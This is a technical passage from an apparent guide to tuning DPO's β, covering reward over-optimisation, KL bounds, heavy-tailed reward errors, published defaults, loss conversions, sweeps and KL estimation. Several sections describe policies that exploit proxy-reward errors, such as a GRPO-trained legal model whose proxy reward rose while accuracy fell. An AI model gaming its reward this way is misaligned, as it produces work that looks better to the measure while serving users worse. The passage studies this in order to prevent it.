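DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in the same TL;DR experiments that showed a regular relationship between β and the final divergence. They trained the three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 preference pairs and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

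Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the 6.9B model. The 1B model began to deteriorate almost immediately and never did well. Further runs with DPO and SLiC on Gemma2-2B and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues gave similar trends.

The loosely constrained runs reached their best win rates after about 25% of one epoch and then got worse. With batches of 128 pairs, an epoch has about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint came at around step 180, soon after the learning rate finished warming up at step 150. Each run was evaluated at only a handful of checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. A practitioner who trains with a small β and keeps only the final model may discard a much better one.

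The results on model size seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. But they kept the reward model fixed while increasing the policy's size. In DPO the policy itself defines the implicit reward, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model, and larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation in both sets of experiments.

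Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning curve to the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as Gao's curve, so the data don't favor either of those two. With 256 evaluation prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to establish a large rise and fall in win rate but too large to locate the peak precisely.

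For a given model size, two training statistics, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs, had no clear relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing. The survey reports something similar for separate reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They consistently beat models without such reasoning on validation tests, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when they were used to train a policy.

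One possible explanation for the fall in performance under DPO is that the loss does not determine the probabilities of unlabelled responses. Another is that the models learn simple features such as length. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. But correcting the loss for length did not remove over-optimisation in the 2.8B model, so length can't fully explain the fall.

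A later comparison supports changing the loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained models on summaries using several methods, for two epochs and with three seeds, and scored them with a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, every earlier method except χPO over-optimised, including those with added regularisation. This is useful independent evidence for χPO, whose theoretical guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The paper's own method reweights the pairs to resemble responses from the current model and clips the weights. It also avoided over-optimisation, at a much lower divergence than the other methods.

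### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't fit a simple formula to the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

Aouad and colleagues propose a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward satisfies

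gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the probability that a given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt. Thus p measures how much prompts overlap. When p = 1, every labelled response is a candidate answer to every prompt.

The first half of the bound, σ√(2K), is the square-root law for a known reward and holds however much data there is. The second half comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are suitable for a new prompt. In the model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward, so the labels give no information about a response that nobody compared. Choosing such a response gives only the average reward, so no policy can do better than the best suitable response in the data.

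It remains to bound the expected maximum. Let Z be the largest gain over the average among the suitable labelled responses, or zero if none beats the average. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · gain) over those responses. Each term has an average of exp(t²σ²/2), so

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and using the fact that exp(t · E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] gives

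E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

Choosing the best t, as in the proof of the square-root law, gives the second half of the bound.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a design can get close to this bound by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. When both K and the amount of relevant data are large, the design's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound, even with noisy labels.

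The two halves are equal at K = log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that divergence, the bound gives no further reason to move.

| Comparisons | K, full overlap (p = 1) | Largest gain, p = 1 | K, little overlap (p = 0.001) | Largest gain, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 1.1 nats | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.4σ | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
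| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the bound by only 21% with full overlap but by 58% with little overlap, because in that case the smaller dataset contains few useful responses for any one prompt.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They repeated the test, this time reweighting the sampled responses by exp(r/λ) rather than using best-of-n.

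For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%, so the returns to data diminish quickly. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B results slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range of M, so the case for √(log M) over log M rests more on theory than on the data.

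The theory's weakest assumption is that rewards are independent. After seeing enough comparisons, a real reward model can generalise, recognising a correct calculation or a rude reply in text that nobody labelled. Real data could therefore support more improvement than a bound based on counting responses suggests. The parameter p represents some of this generalisation, but nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The experiments also involved no human labels or policy training, and best-of-8,192 sampling reaches a divergence of only about 8 nats from the reference model.

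The K in the table is not a limit for DPO. For the 92,000 TL;DR pairs with full overlap, K would be 12.1 nats, far below the 45 and 69 nats that Song and colleagues measured for their DPO models. Part of that divergence probably came from changes unrelated to the reward. The bound also becomes flat beyond K, which doesn't imply that quality must fall. The slow growth of K does carry over to DPO. When prompts overlap fully, a hundred times as much data supports only about 4.6 more nats, so a larger dataset is a weak reason to loosen the constraint a lot.

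### When a small divergence is not safe

A KL limit can fail to protect against errors in the reward, contrary to the assumption so far. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows mathematically that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence, with no gain in true quality. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

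The proof raises the probability of extreme scores just enough to increase the average. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above x is 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising it to 1% increases the average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 increases the average by about the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In the second case, 99.999% of the model's responses still come from the same distribution as the reference model's, so if the high scores are errors, the model is no better than before.

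This doesn't work with an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above x is e⁻ˣ. Either change would raise the average score by about 10 and the divergence by about 10 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality keeps rising as λ falls.

Whether the danger is real depends on how actual reward models distribute their scores. The paper tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores for 16,000 responses generated by a chat model looked approximately normal, but one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with very high scores found one 1.9 points above the average, but the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the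 average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

Even when such policies exist, training may not find them. According to the paper, the risk is greater when engineers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because training can then raise the score by making rare errors more extreme without increasing the divergence. Bounding the reward removes the problem but can do harm when the extreme values are real. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and clipping the rewards would leave a trading system with no incentive to limit losses beyond the clipping threshold.

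DPO's implicit reward can't have a heavy upper tail under the reference model. The average of π/π_ref over the reference model's responses is 1, so the chance that log(π/π_ref) exceeds u is at most e⁻ᵘ. The objection therefore applies mainly to RLHF with a separate reward model.

Light tails also do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes it to errors that depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for mediocre answers and absent for good ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, even though the errors have light tails and no overall bias.

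A stricter measure of distance helps with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has increased greatly. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the trained model's responses. The two changes in the example have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats but order-2 Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme change is now penalised more. In the paper's experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did.

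Quality can also fall when the measured divergence is very small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 and the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, but accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. If the logged KL is per token, 0.007 amounts to about 3.6 nats over a 500-token answer, which is not so small. Even then, no fixed KL threshold could have replaced checking accuracy.

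The tail of the error is difficult to check in advance because a sample almost never contains the responses that matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) leaves open how best to infer the tail from a sample, and suggests optimising the proxy only up to some quantile. For example, a policy that picks at random from the top 5% of the reference model's responses has a divergence of 3.0 nats and makes no response more than 20 times as likely as before. An error with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model would then have at most a one-in-fifty-million chance, however high its score.

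## Choosing a starting value: published defaults and their justification

None of the theory so far gives a number for β without extra measurements, so most people start from a value someone else has used. The most common is 0.1, which comes from the original DPO paper and was barely tuned there. Other values have since spread the same way. Some of them multiply a different quantity, so a number copied from one setup can be wrong for another by a factor of several hundred.

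### Where 0.1 came from

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues list β = 0.1 as the default for their experiments, along with batches of 64 pairs, the RMSprop optimiser and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For TL;DR summarisation they used 0.5 and kept the other settings the same. They give no reason for either value. They write that they "did not meaningfully tune" β for summarisation, so DPO might do better there than they report. They tried four values in the film-review experiment, but to trace reward against divergence rather than to pick a default.

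The lack of tuning was part of the paper's case for DPO, since a method that works with almost none is easier to use than PPO. The experiments are fair evidence that 0.1 and 0.5 were workable for models of up to 6 billion parameters, but no evidence that either was the best.

Hugging Face then adopted the DPO paper's default of 0.1 in its open-source training library, TRL. The library's manual page for DPO, *DPO Trainer*, gives no reason for the value, which was already the default in an early version of the page. TRL's default learning rate also matches the paper's, but most of the other training settings do not. By default, TRL uses AdamW instead of RMSprop, omits the 150 warmup steps, and sets the batch size to 8 pairs per device.

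Some papers also took β = 0.1 from earlier work. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an open language model, uses this value with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for three epochs, and cites the 2023 Tülu 2 paper by Ivison and colleagues for these settings.

A value of 0.01 has a similar history. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) uses it and cites as precedent zephyr-7b-dpo, a chat model in the family that began with *Zephyr* (2023). Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published methods in TRL, also gives 0.01 for WPO and RPO, two 2024 methods that keep DPO's sigmoid loss and add weights or a likelihood term. There are therefore precedents for saturation margins of both 50 and 500 nats.

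### The value of 5 and the length-normalised loss

Several recent open models use β = 5 with a loss that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Because of this division, the constraint is not far tighter than β = 0.1 in a loss without it.

A β of 5, used with length-normalised DPO, has more evidence behind it than 0.1 does. *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 models, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall. The team then tuned that version further and chose β = 5 for both the 8B and the 70B model.

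*Olmo 3* (2025) kept β = 5 for two reasoning models and an instruction-following model, and swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs instead. With more training, performance rose to a peak that depended on the task, then fell. The team therefore controlled how far the models moved from the reference model mainly through the learning rate and the amount of data. The final learning rates differ by a factor of 14 across the three models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 recipe, so reusing a recipe's β does not mean its other settings will transfer.

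Later papers mostly adopted β = 5 without testing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) copied it from Olmo 3, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used it to train OLMo 2 7B. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used 5 for seven of its eight models and 0.5 for OLMo 2 1B. It took the settings for six of the eight from the developers' papers but used the length-normalised loss for all eight, so any β chosen for the ordinary loss would have needed converting. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), by contrast, swept both β and the learning rate.

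### Values in current use

Companies that offer DPO as a service publish less about their choice of β. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to its Tinker training service, advises starting at 0.1 and adjusting for the dataset. AWS uses 0.01 in its SageMaker example. According to its *Direct preference optimization* guide, OpenAI accepts any value from 0 to 2 and by default chooses one itself, without disclosing it. Its fine-tuning platform is now closed to new users. Microsoft, which offered DPO for GPT-4o, says β is typically between 0.1 and 0.5.

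In the table, "sum" means the loss adds the log-ratios of all tokens, and "average" means it divides that total by the response length.

| Source | Model | Loss | β | Learning rate | Basis for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Up to 6B | DPO, sum | 0.1; 0.5 for summaries | 10⁻⁶ | None stated |
| Hugging Face (TRL) | Any | DPO, sum | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | None stated |
| Thinking Machines (Tinker) | Llama 3.2 1B, as an example | DPO, sum | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | None stated |
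| AWS (SageMaker) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as an example | DPO | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | None stated |
| OpenAI | Hosted models | DPO | Automatic, or 0 to 2 | – | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o | DPO | 0.1 to 0.5 | – | None stated |
| *OLMo* | OLMo 7B | DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Precedent (Tülu 2) |
| *Tulu 3* | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | DPO, average | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Reported trials |
| *Olmo 3* | 7B Think; 32B Think; 7B Instruct | DPO, average | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸; 7 × 10⁻⁸; 10⁻⁶ | Kept fixed while other settings varied |
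| *When Data is the Algorithm* | SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and five others; OLMo 2 1B | DPO, average | 5; 0.5 for OLMo 2 1B | Fixed for each model | Mostly precedent |

Only the Tülu 3 value is based on reported trials. SageMaker's permitted range for β ends at 0.1, where Microsoft's typical range begins. The learning rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 100, so copying a β without its learning rate reproduces only part of the setting. The rates differ partly because some of these runs update every weight and others train only small added matrices. Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵ for such matrices, ten times TRL's ordinary default.

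### Converting between sums and averages

Write ℓ_w and ℓ_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and n_w and n_l for their lengths in tokens. The length-normalised loss is

−log σ(β · (ℓ_w/n_w − ℓ_l/n_l))

If both responses have n tokens, the expression inside the sigmoid is (β/n) · Δ, so a coefficient of β on the average acts like β/n on the sum. For 300-token responses, β = 5 on the average acts like 5/300, or about 0.017, on the sum.

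| Length of both responses, tokens | Sum equivalent of β = 5 on the average | Average equivalent of β = 0.1 on the sum | Per-token difference at saturation, β = 0.1 on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 nat |
| 300 | 0.017 | 30 | 0.17 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.05 nats |
| 8,000 | 0.0006 | 800 | 0.006 nats |

If β = 5 multiplies the per-token average, a pair saturates at a difference of 1 nat per token, however long the responses are, but with β = 0.1 multiplying the sum over tokens, long responses saturate after a tiny change in each token's log-probability. This matters most for reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens, and is a good reason to use the average for them.

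Dividing a length-normalised β by response length gives an exact DPO equivalent only when the two responses are equally long. For a preferred response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, β = 5 acts like 0.017 on the preferred response and 0.05 on the rejected one. The two losses can also rank the same pair differently. If training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred response by 15 nats and that of the rejected one by 10, the summed margin is −5 nats and the pair is wrongly ranked under DPO. Per token, the preferred response has lost 0.05 nats and the rejected one 0.10, so the pair is correctly ranked under the length-normalised loss.

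The derivation of DPO also no longer holds when the two responses differ in length, because log Z(x) doesn't cancel once it is divided by two different lengths. In the length-normalised loss, β is therefore no longer the ratio of the KL penalty coefficient to the annotators' noise, even in theory. It is a useful scale, but it has no exact counterpart in the RLHF objective.

The two conventions are easy to confuse. *When Data is the Algorithm* wrongly describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, though the standard loss uses sums. The configuration that Hugging Face lists under Tülu 3 selects the length-normalised loss but sets no β, so TRL uses its default of 0.1, which is fifty times smaller than Tülu 3's value. For 300-token responses, this is equivalent to a β of about 0.0003 in the summed loss. A pair's loss would saturate only at a difference of 50 nats per token, which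 never occurs in practice.

The opposite mistake is to use β = 5 with the ordinary loss, which sums log-probabilities over the response's tokens. The loss on a pair then saturates at a margin of 1 nat for the whole response, so the model hardly has to change. *Alignment Pretraining* used TRL's trainer with β = 5 and lists the algorithm as DPO. TRL uses the summed loss by default, so anyone repeating that setup has to find out whether β = 5 was used with that loss or another one.

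### Other losses

SimPO also averages over tokens, but it compares the log-probabilities themselves, with no reference model to subtract, and it adds a target γ:

−log σ(β · (average log-probability of y_w − average log-probability of y_l) − γ)

Hugging Face gives β = 2.5 and γ = 1.375 for reproducing the SimPO paper. With these values, the expression inside the sigmoid is zero when the preferred response leads by 0.55 nats per token, and 5 when it leads by 2.55. Dividing β by the response length, which gives 0.008 for 300 tokens, does not produce an equivalent β for DPO, because a DPO pair starts with a margin of zero while a SimPO pair's starting margin depends on the initial model.

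TRL uses the name `beta` for quantities that have little in common. Under IPO, `beta` is τ, and a value of 0.1 sets a target margin of 5 nats in the published form of the loss. Under the hinge loss, `beta` is the reciprocal of the margin, so at 0.1 a pair stops contributing once its margin reaches 10 nats. With DPO, the loss at 0.1 approaches saturation near 50 nats.

The entry for SPPO, a self-play method, is 0.001. The SPPO loss pushes the implicit reward towards 1/2 for the preferred response and −1/2 for the rejected one. If implicit reward means β times the log-ratio, as elsewhere in TRL, these targets correspond to log-ratios of 500 and −500 nats, and few preferred responses are improbable enough under the reference model for their log-ratio to rise that far.

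In ORPO, `beta` weights one term of the loss. In reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO, it is the coefficient on the KL penalty, λ. The β values of 0.03 to 0.1 that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists for PPO are also values of λ. They come from a different stage of training than DPO, although they resemble ordinary DPO settings.

### Image and video models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, often 1,000. The log-probability of the whole process is a sum over those steps, which is too expensive to compute for every pair. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation of DPO to these models, therefore draws one step at random and compares how accurately the trained model and the reference predict the noise at that step. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, write its loss as

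−log σ(−β · T · ω · D)

T is the number of steps, and ω is a weight that depends on the step. For each image, the change in error is the trained model's squared prediction error minus the reference model's. D, which replaces the margin, is the change for the preferred image minus the change for the rejected one. It is negative when training has improved predictions more for the preferred image.

With β = 5 and T = 1,000, the loss multiplies ωD by 5,000. Software that treats β · T as a single setting would list 5,000 for the same training run, which is 50,000 times DPO's default. The larger number does not make the constraint tighter, because D is a small difference between squared errors rather than a log-ratio over a whole response. At ω = 1, the loss for a pair saturates when D reaches −0.001.

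The right β for image models also depends on whether the error is averaged or summed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a 512×512-pixel image internally as 16,384 numbers, so the summed squared error is 16,384 times the average, and switching from the average to the sum requires dividing β by 16,384 to keep the loss the same.

The SIPO paper tested how sensitive Diffusion-DPO is to β by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a fixed duration at each value. Scores on HPSv2, an automatic measure of human preference for images, peaked around β = 1 and fell slightly at 10. At very small values they dropped far below the model's score before this training, so starting at 0.01, as is common for language models, would be a poor choice here. Elsewhere the paper reports 5 as the best setting for images and 2 for video, so the useful range seems broad, roughly 1 to 10 in these units. The test was run by researchers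 promoting a competing method and covers only one model and one score, but the drop at small β is too large to dismiss as noise.

A well-chosen β did not prevent longer training from reducing quality. Diffusion-DPO at β = 2 raised the overall quality score of the video model CogVideoX-2B from 80.91 to 81.16 after 500 steps, but the score had fallen to 67.28 after 1,000 steps.

### Working out a first value

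The published values of β make more sense when expressed as movement per token. At β = 0.5, a pair of 50-token summaries saturates at 10 nats, or 0.2 nats per token. At β = 0.1, a pair of 250-token answers saturates at 50 nats, also 0.2 nats per token. Rafailov and colleagues don't explain their higher value for summaries, so the match may be a coincidence, but the pattern is sensible to copy. The length-normalised recipes with β = 5 allow 1 nat per token.

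This suggests a heuristic for calculating a starting value from the arithmetic of the loss, though its adjustments are rough.

1. Find out whether the code sums or averages, and measure the typical response length n.
2. Choose the margin M, in nats for the whole response, at which a typical pair should saturate. Between 0.2n and 1n is in line with published practice. A small dataset is a reason to stay near 0.2n.
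3. Set β = 5/M for a summed loss or 5n/M for an averaged one.
4. Adjust for label noise.
5. Check how far the responses lie from the model's own outputs.

Having two annotators label a sample of the pairs independently gives an estimate of the error rate for the noise adjustment. If each errs at rate ε, they agree on a share (1 − ε)² + ε² of the pairs, so 82% agreement implies an error rate of about 10%. Error rates depend heavily on the pairs. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, raters agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's best ones, which implies an error rate of about 23%, and 87% of the time when one of the summaries came from PPO at a much worse sampling setting, which implies about 7%.

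If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the model should not assign any label a probability above 1 − ε. Label smoothing enforces this limit by putting the loss's minimum at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, so β can stay the same. Without smoothing, multiplying β by 5/log((1 − ε)/ε) makes pairs saturate at about the same margin. This factor is 2.3 for an error rate of 10% and 4.1 for 23%.

The formula β = λ/s instead gives a smaller β for noisier labels, but it assumes that the model learns how often annotators disagree. With one label per pair, the model may learn mistaken labels as if they were correct, and a larger β limits the damage. The factor probably overcorrects, because contradictory labels on similar pairs already keep the margins small.

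The dataset's distance from the model's own outputs is harder to measure. One can compare the reference model's average log-probability per token on the dataset with its average on its own answers. A large gap means that the margins mostly concern text the model is very unlikely to produce. Thinking Machines warns that a sharp mismatch leads to strange behaviour, and recommends either doing a light round of supervised fine-tuning first or using preference pairs sampled from the model. OpenAI also recommends fine-tuning on some of the preferred responses before DPO.

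In the SIPO paper, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on 700,000 labelled images from stronger generators made it worse. The model could hardly have produced those images itself. If neither remedy is possible, doubling β is a cautious guess, but it doesn't fix the mismatch between the training data and the model.

Suppose a team has 20,000 pairs of answers of about 300 tokens, written by another company's model, and trains with the summed loss. The dataset is small, so the team picks 0.2 nats per token, which makes M = 60 nats and β = 5/60 = 0.083. Two annotators agree on 82% of a sample, so the team multiplies β by 2.3 to get 0.19. The reference model assigns the answers a log-probability of −1.4 nats per token, compared with −0.6 for its own answers. The team therefore fine-tunes it on the preferred answers, which raises the figure to −0.8, uses the resulting model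 as the new reference, and keeps β at 0.19.

A team that accepted more divergence, 1 nat per token, would get 0.038. The default of 0.1 lies between the two values, so the calculation gives little reason to change it for answers of this length. With the same noise, 0.1 is below the range for 50-token summaries (0.23 to 1.1) and above the range for 8,000-token reasoning traces (0.0014 to 0.007), so the calculation does give reason to change it for those lengths.

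TRL logs `rewards/margins` as βΔ, so it has to be divided by β before it can be compared with these margins, which are in nats. The logged value is worth checking against the separate rewards for the two responses. In the sample output in Tinker's guide, the average rewards are 0.0536 and 0.0322, which differ by 0.0215, but the printed margin is 0.0021. With β = 0.1, the code seems to have multiplied by β twice. The printed loss of 0.684 supports the larger figure, because an average βΔ of 0.0021 can't bring the loss below 0.692. The true margin was therefore about 0.21 nats, rather than the 0.02 implied by the printed value.

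## Running a sweep and judging the result

A team can calculate a first value of β, but it has to train models to find out whether that value suits the data. In a sweep, the team trains the same starting model several times with different settings and compares the results. The comparison is informative only if the runs are otherwise alike and the team judges them by the quality of the models' outputs.

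### Choosing the runs

Successive values of β should differ by a constant factor, because the margin at which a pair saturates is inversely proportional to β. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 halves that margin, from 500 nats to 250, whereas going from 0.09 to 0.10 lowers it only from 56 to 50. For a calculated starting value of 0.05, a reasonable grid is 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. If the best result comes from either end of the grid, the team needs to add a value beyond that end.

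Each β also needs its own learning rate. With one rate for the whole grid, some runs may learn too little and others may overshoot, which is easy to mistake for an effect of β. Three rates, each about three times the last, are a sensible minimum. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), puts the best rate for preference training at typically a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, for example 10⁻⁶. That figure comes from APO-zero, another preference loss, so for DPO it is only a place to centre the search. Teams using LoRA should also keep its rank and scaling factor, alpha, fixed, because the effective learning rate scales with alpha divided by rank, as AWS notes.

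Testing five values of β and three learning rates with three random seeds each takes 45 runs. Running the 15 combinations once, then retraining the best three with three new seeds each, takes 24. The final comparison should use only the new seeds, since a setting that scored best in a single round probably had some luck.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, ran a much larger grid over β, learning rate and number of epochs on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. Their experiments covered three losses and took about 86,000 GPU hours. With DPO, they tried β from 0.01 to 0.5. Smaller values gave higher scores but also a wider spread between runs, and they considered 0.05 the best balance. Many of the DPO runs never improved on the supervised fine-tuned model. A team that can do only a few runs should therefore consider both a β's best result and how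 it does across learning rates.

Saving checkpoints throughout each run takes little extra work, and they should be closest together near the start. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues for two epochs at β = 0.1. The win rate peaked within the first 10% of an epoch, but the KL divergence and the length of the answers kept rising after that. Checkpoints at 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of an epoch would catch such a peak. If an early checkpoint performs best, it is worth repeating the run with a learning-rate schedule that ends at that point, because the learning rate was still high there in the original run.

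Fifteen runs with six checkpoints each give 90 candidates. If all have a true win rate of 50% and the team tests each on 256 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the luckiest of 90 independent candidates would look nearly 8 points better than it is. The real exaggeration is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and answer the same prompts, but it can still exceed the differences the sweep is meant to find. The team therefore needs to measure the winner on a second set of prompts that it uses only once.

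### Estimating the divergence

Measuring the KL divergence requires generating text with the trained model. The simplest method, the Monte Carlo estimate, draws M responses, computes the log-ratio of each and takes the average:

KL ≈ (1/M) · sum of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with each y sampled from π

The expected value of the average log-ratio over M sampled responses is exactly the KL divergence. However, individual log-ratios vary widely, and the average of a few can be negative, even though a KL divergence never is. The variance of the average is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by M, so halving the standard error takes four times as many responses.

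Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, derive a less noisy estimate from the same samples, using a statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. At each token position, it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

KL ≈ (1/M) · sum over responses and positions of KL(π(next token | text so far) ‖ π_ref(next token | text so far))

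Suppose that at one position the trained model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, while the reference model gives each 50%. The Monte Carlo estimate adds 0.59 nats if the sampled token is "yes" and −1.61 if it is "no". The Rao–Blackwellised estimate adds their weighted average, 0.37 nats, in both cases. It can never be negative, and its variance is never higher than the Monte Carlo estimate's. It still varies from sample to sample because the text before each position varies. It takes little extra computation because both models already compute their full next-token distributions when they score a response.

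To compare the Monte Carlo and Rao–Blackwellised estimates of KL divergence, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and sampled responses to 512 prompts. The KL divergence was 6.76 nats per sequence. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats for the Monte Carlo estimate and 0.11 for the Rao–Blackwellised one. The Monte Carlo estimate would need about twice as many responses to match that.

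Many RLHF libraries use another estimate, which John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. This addition averages zero and makes every term non-negative, but in the same test the estimate was 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio π_ref/π is very large for responses that the reference model often gives and the trained model hardly ever does. The estimate can be up to one nat too low when a sample contains no such responses, as most do not, and it jumps when one appears. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, though the absence of these rare responses would also lower it.

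The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough idea of how many responses to draw. If rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², the log-ratio under that policy has variance σ²/λ², which is twice the KL divergence. The standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate is then about

√(2 · KL / M)

For the film reviews, this gives 0.16 nats, the same as the measured value. With 256 responses, the error is about 0.09 nats at a divergence of 1 nat and 0.6 nats at a divergence of 50 nats. Differences between prompts add to this error, so one response to each of many prompts is better than many responses to a few.

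Sampling settings can bias the estimate. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) tracked KL during training on 40 prompts, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. The low temperature makes likely tokens likelier, and top-p sampling discards the least likely ones. In the example above, a temperature of 0.7 would raise the expected Monte Carlo estimate from 0.37 to 0.50 nats, and a top-p of 0.8 would raise it to 0.59 because "no" would never appear. Measuring the divergence between the models themselves requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation, even if users will get answers at other settings.

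The responses must also come from the trained model. *HPS* (2025), which compared values of β from 0.1 to 1, instead calculates its "KL" on the preferred responses in the test set. DPO often makes those responses less likely, and when it does, their average log-ratio is negative even though the model has moved far from the reference.

### Plotting quality against divergence

The team can then plot each checkpoint with KL on the horizontal axis and held-out quality on the vertical axis. If the curves for different values of β coincide, β only determines how far along the curve a run gets, and any value that reaches the desired divergence will do. If the curve for one β lies above the others, that β gives a better model at the same divergence.

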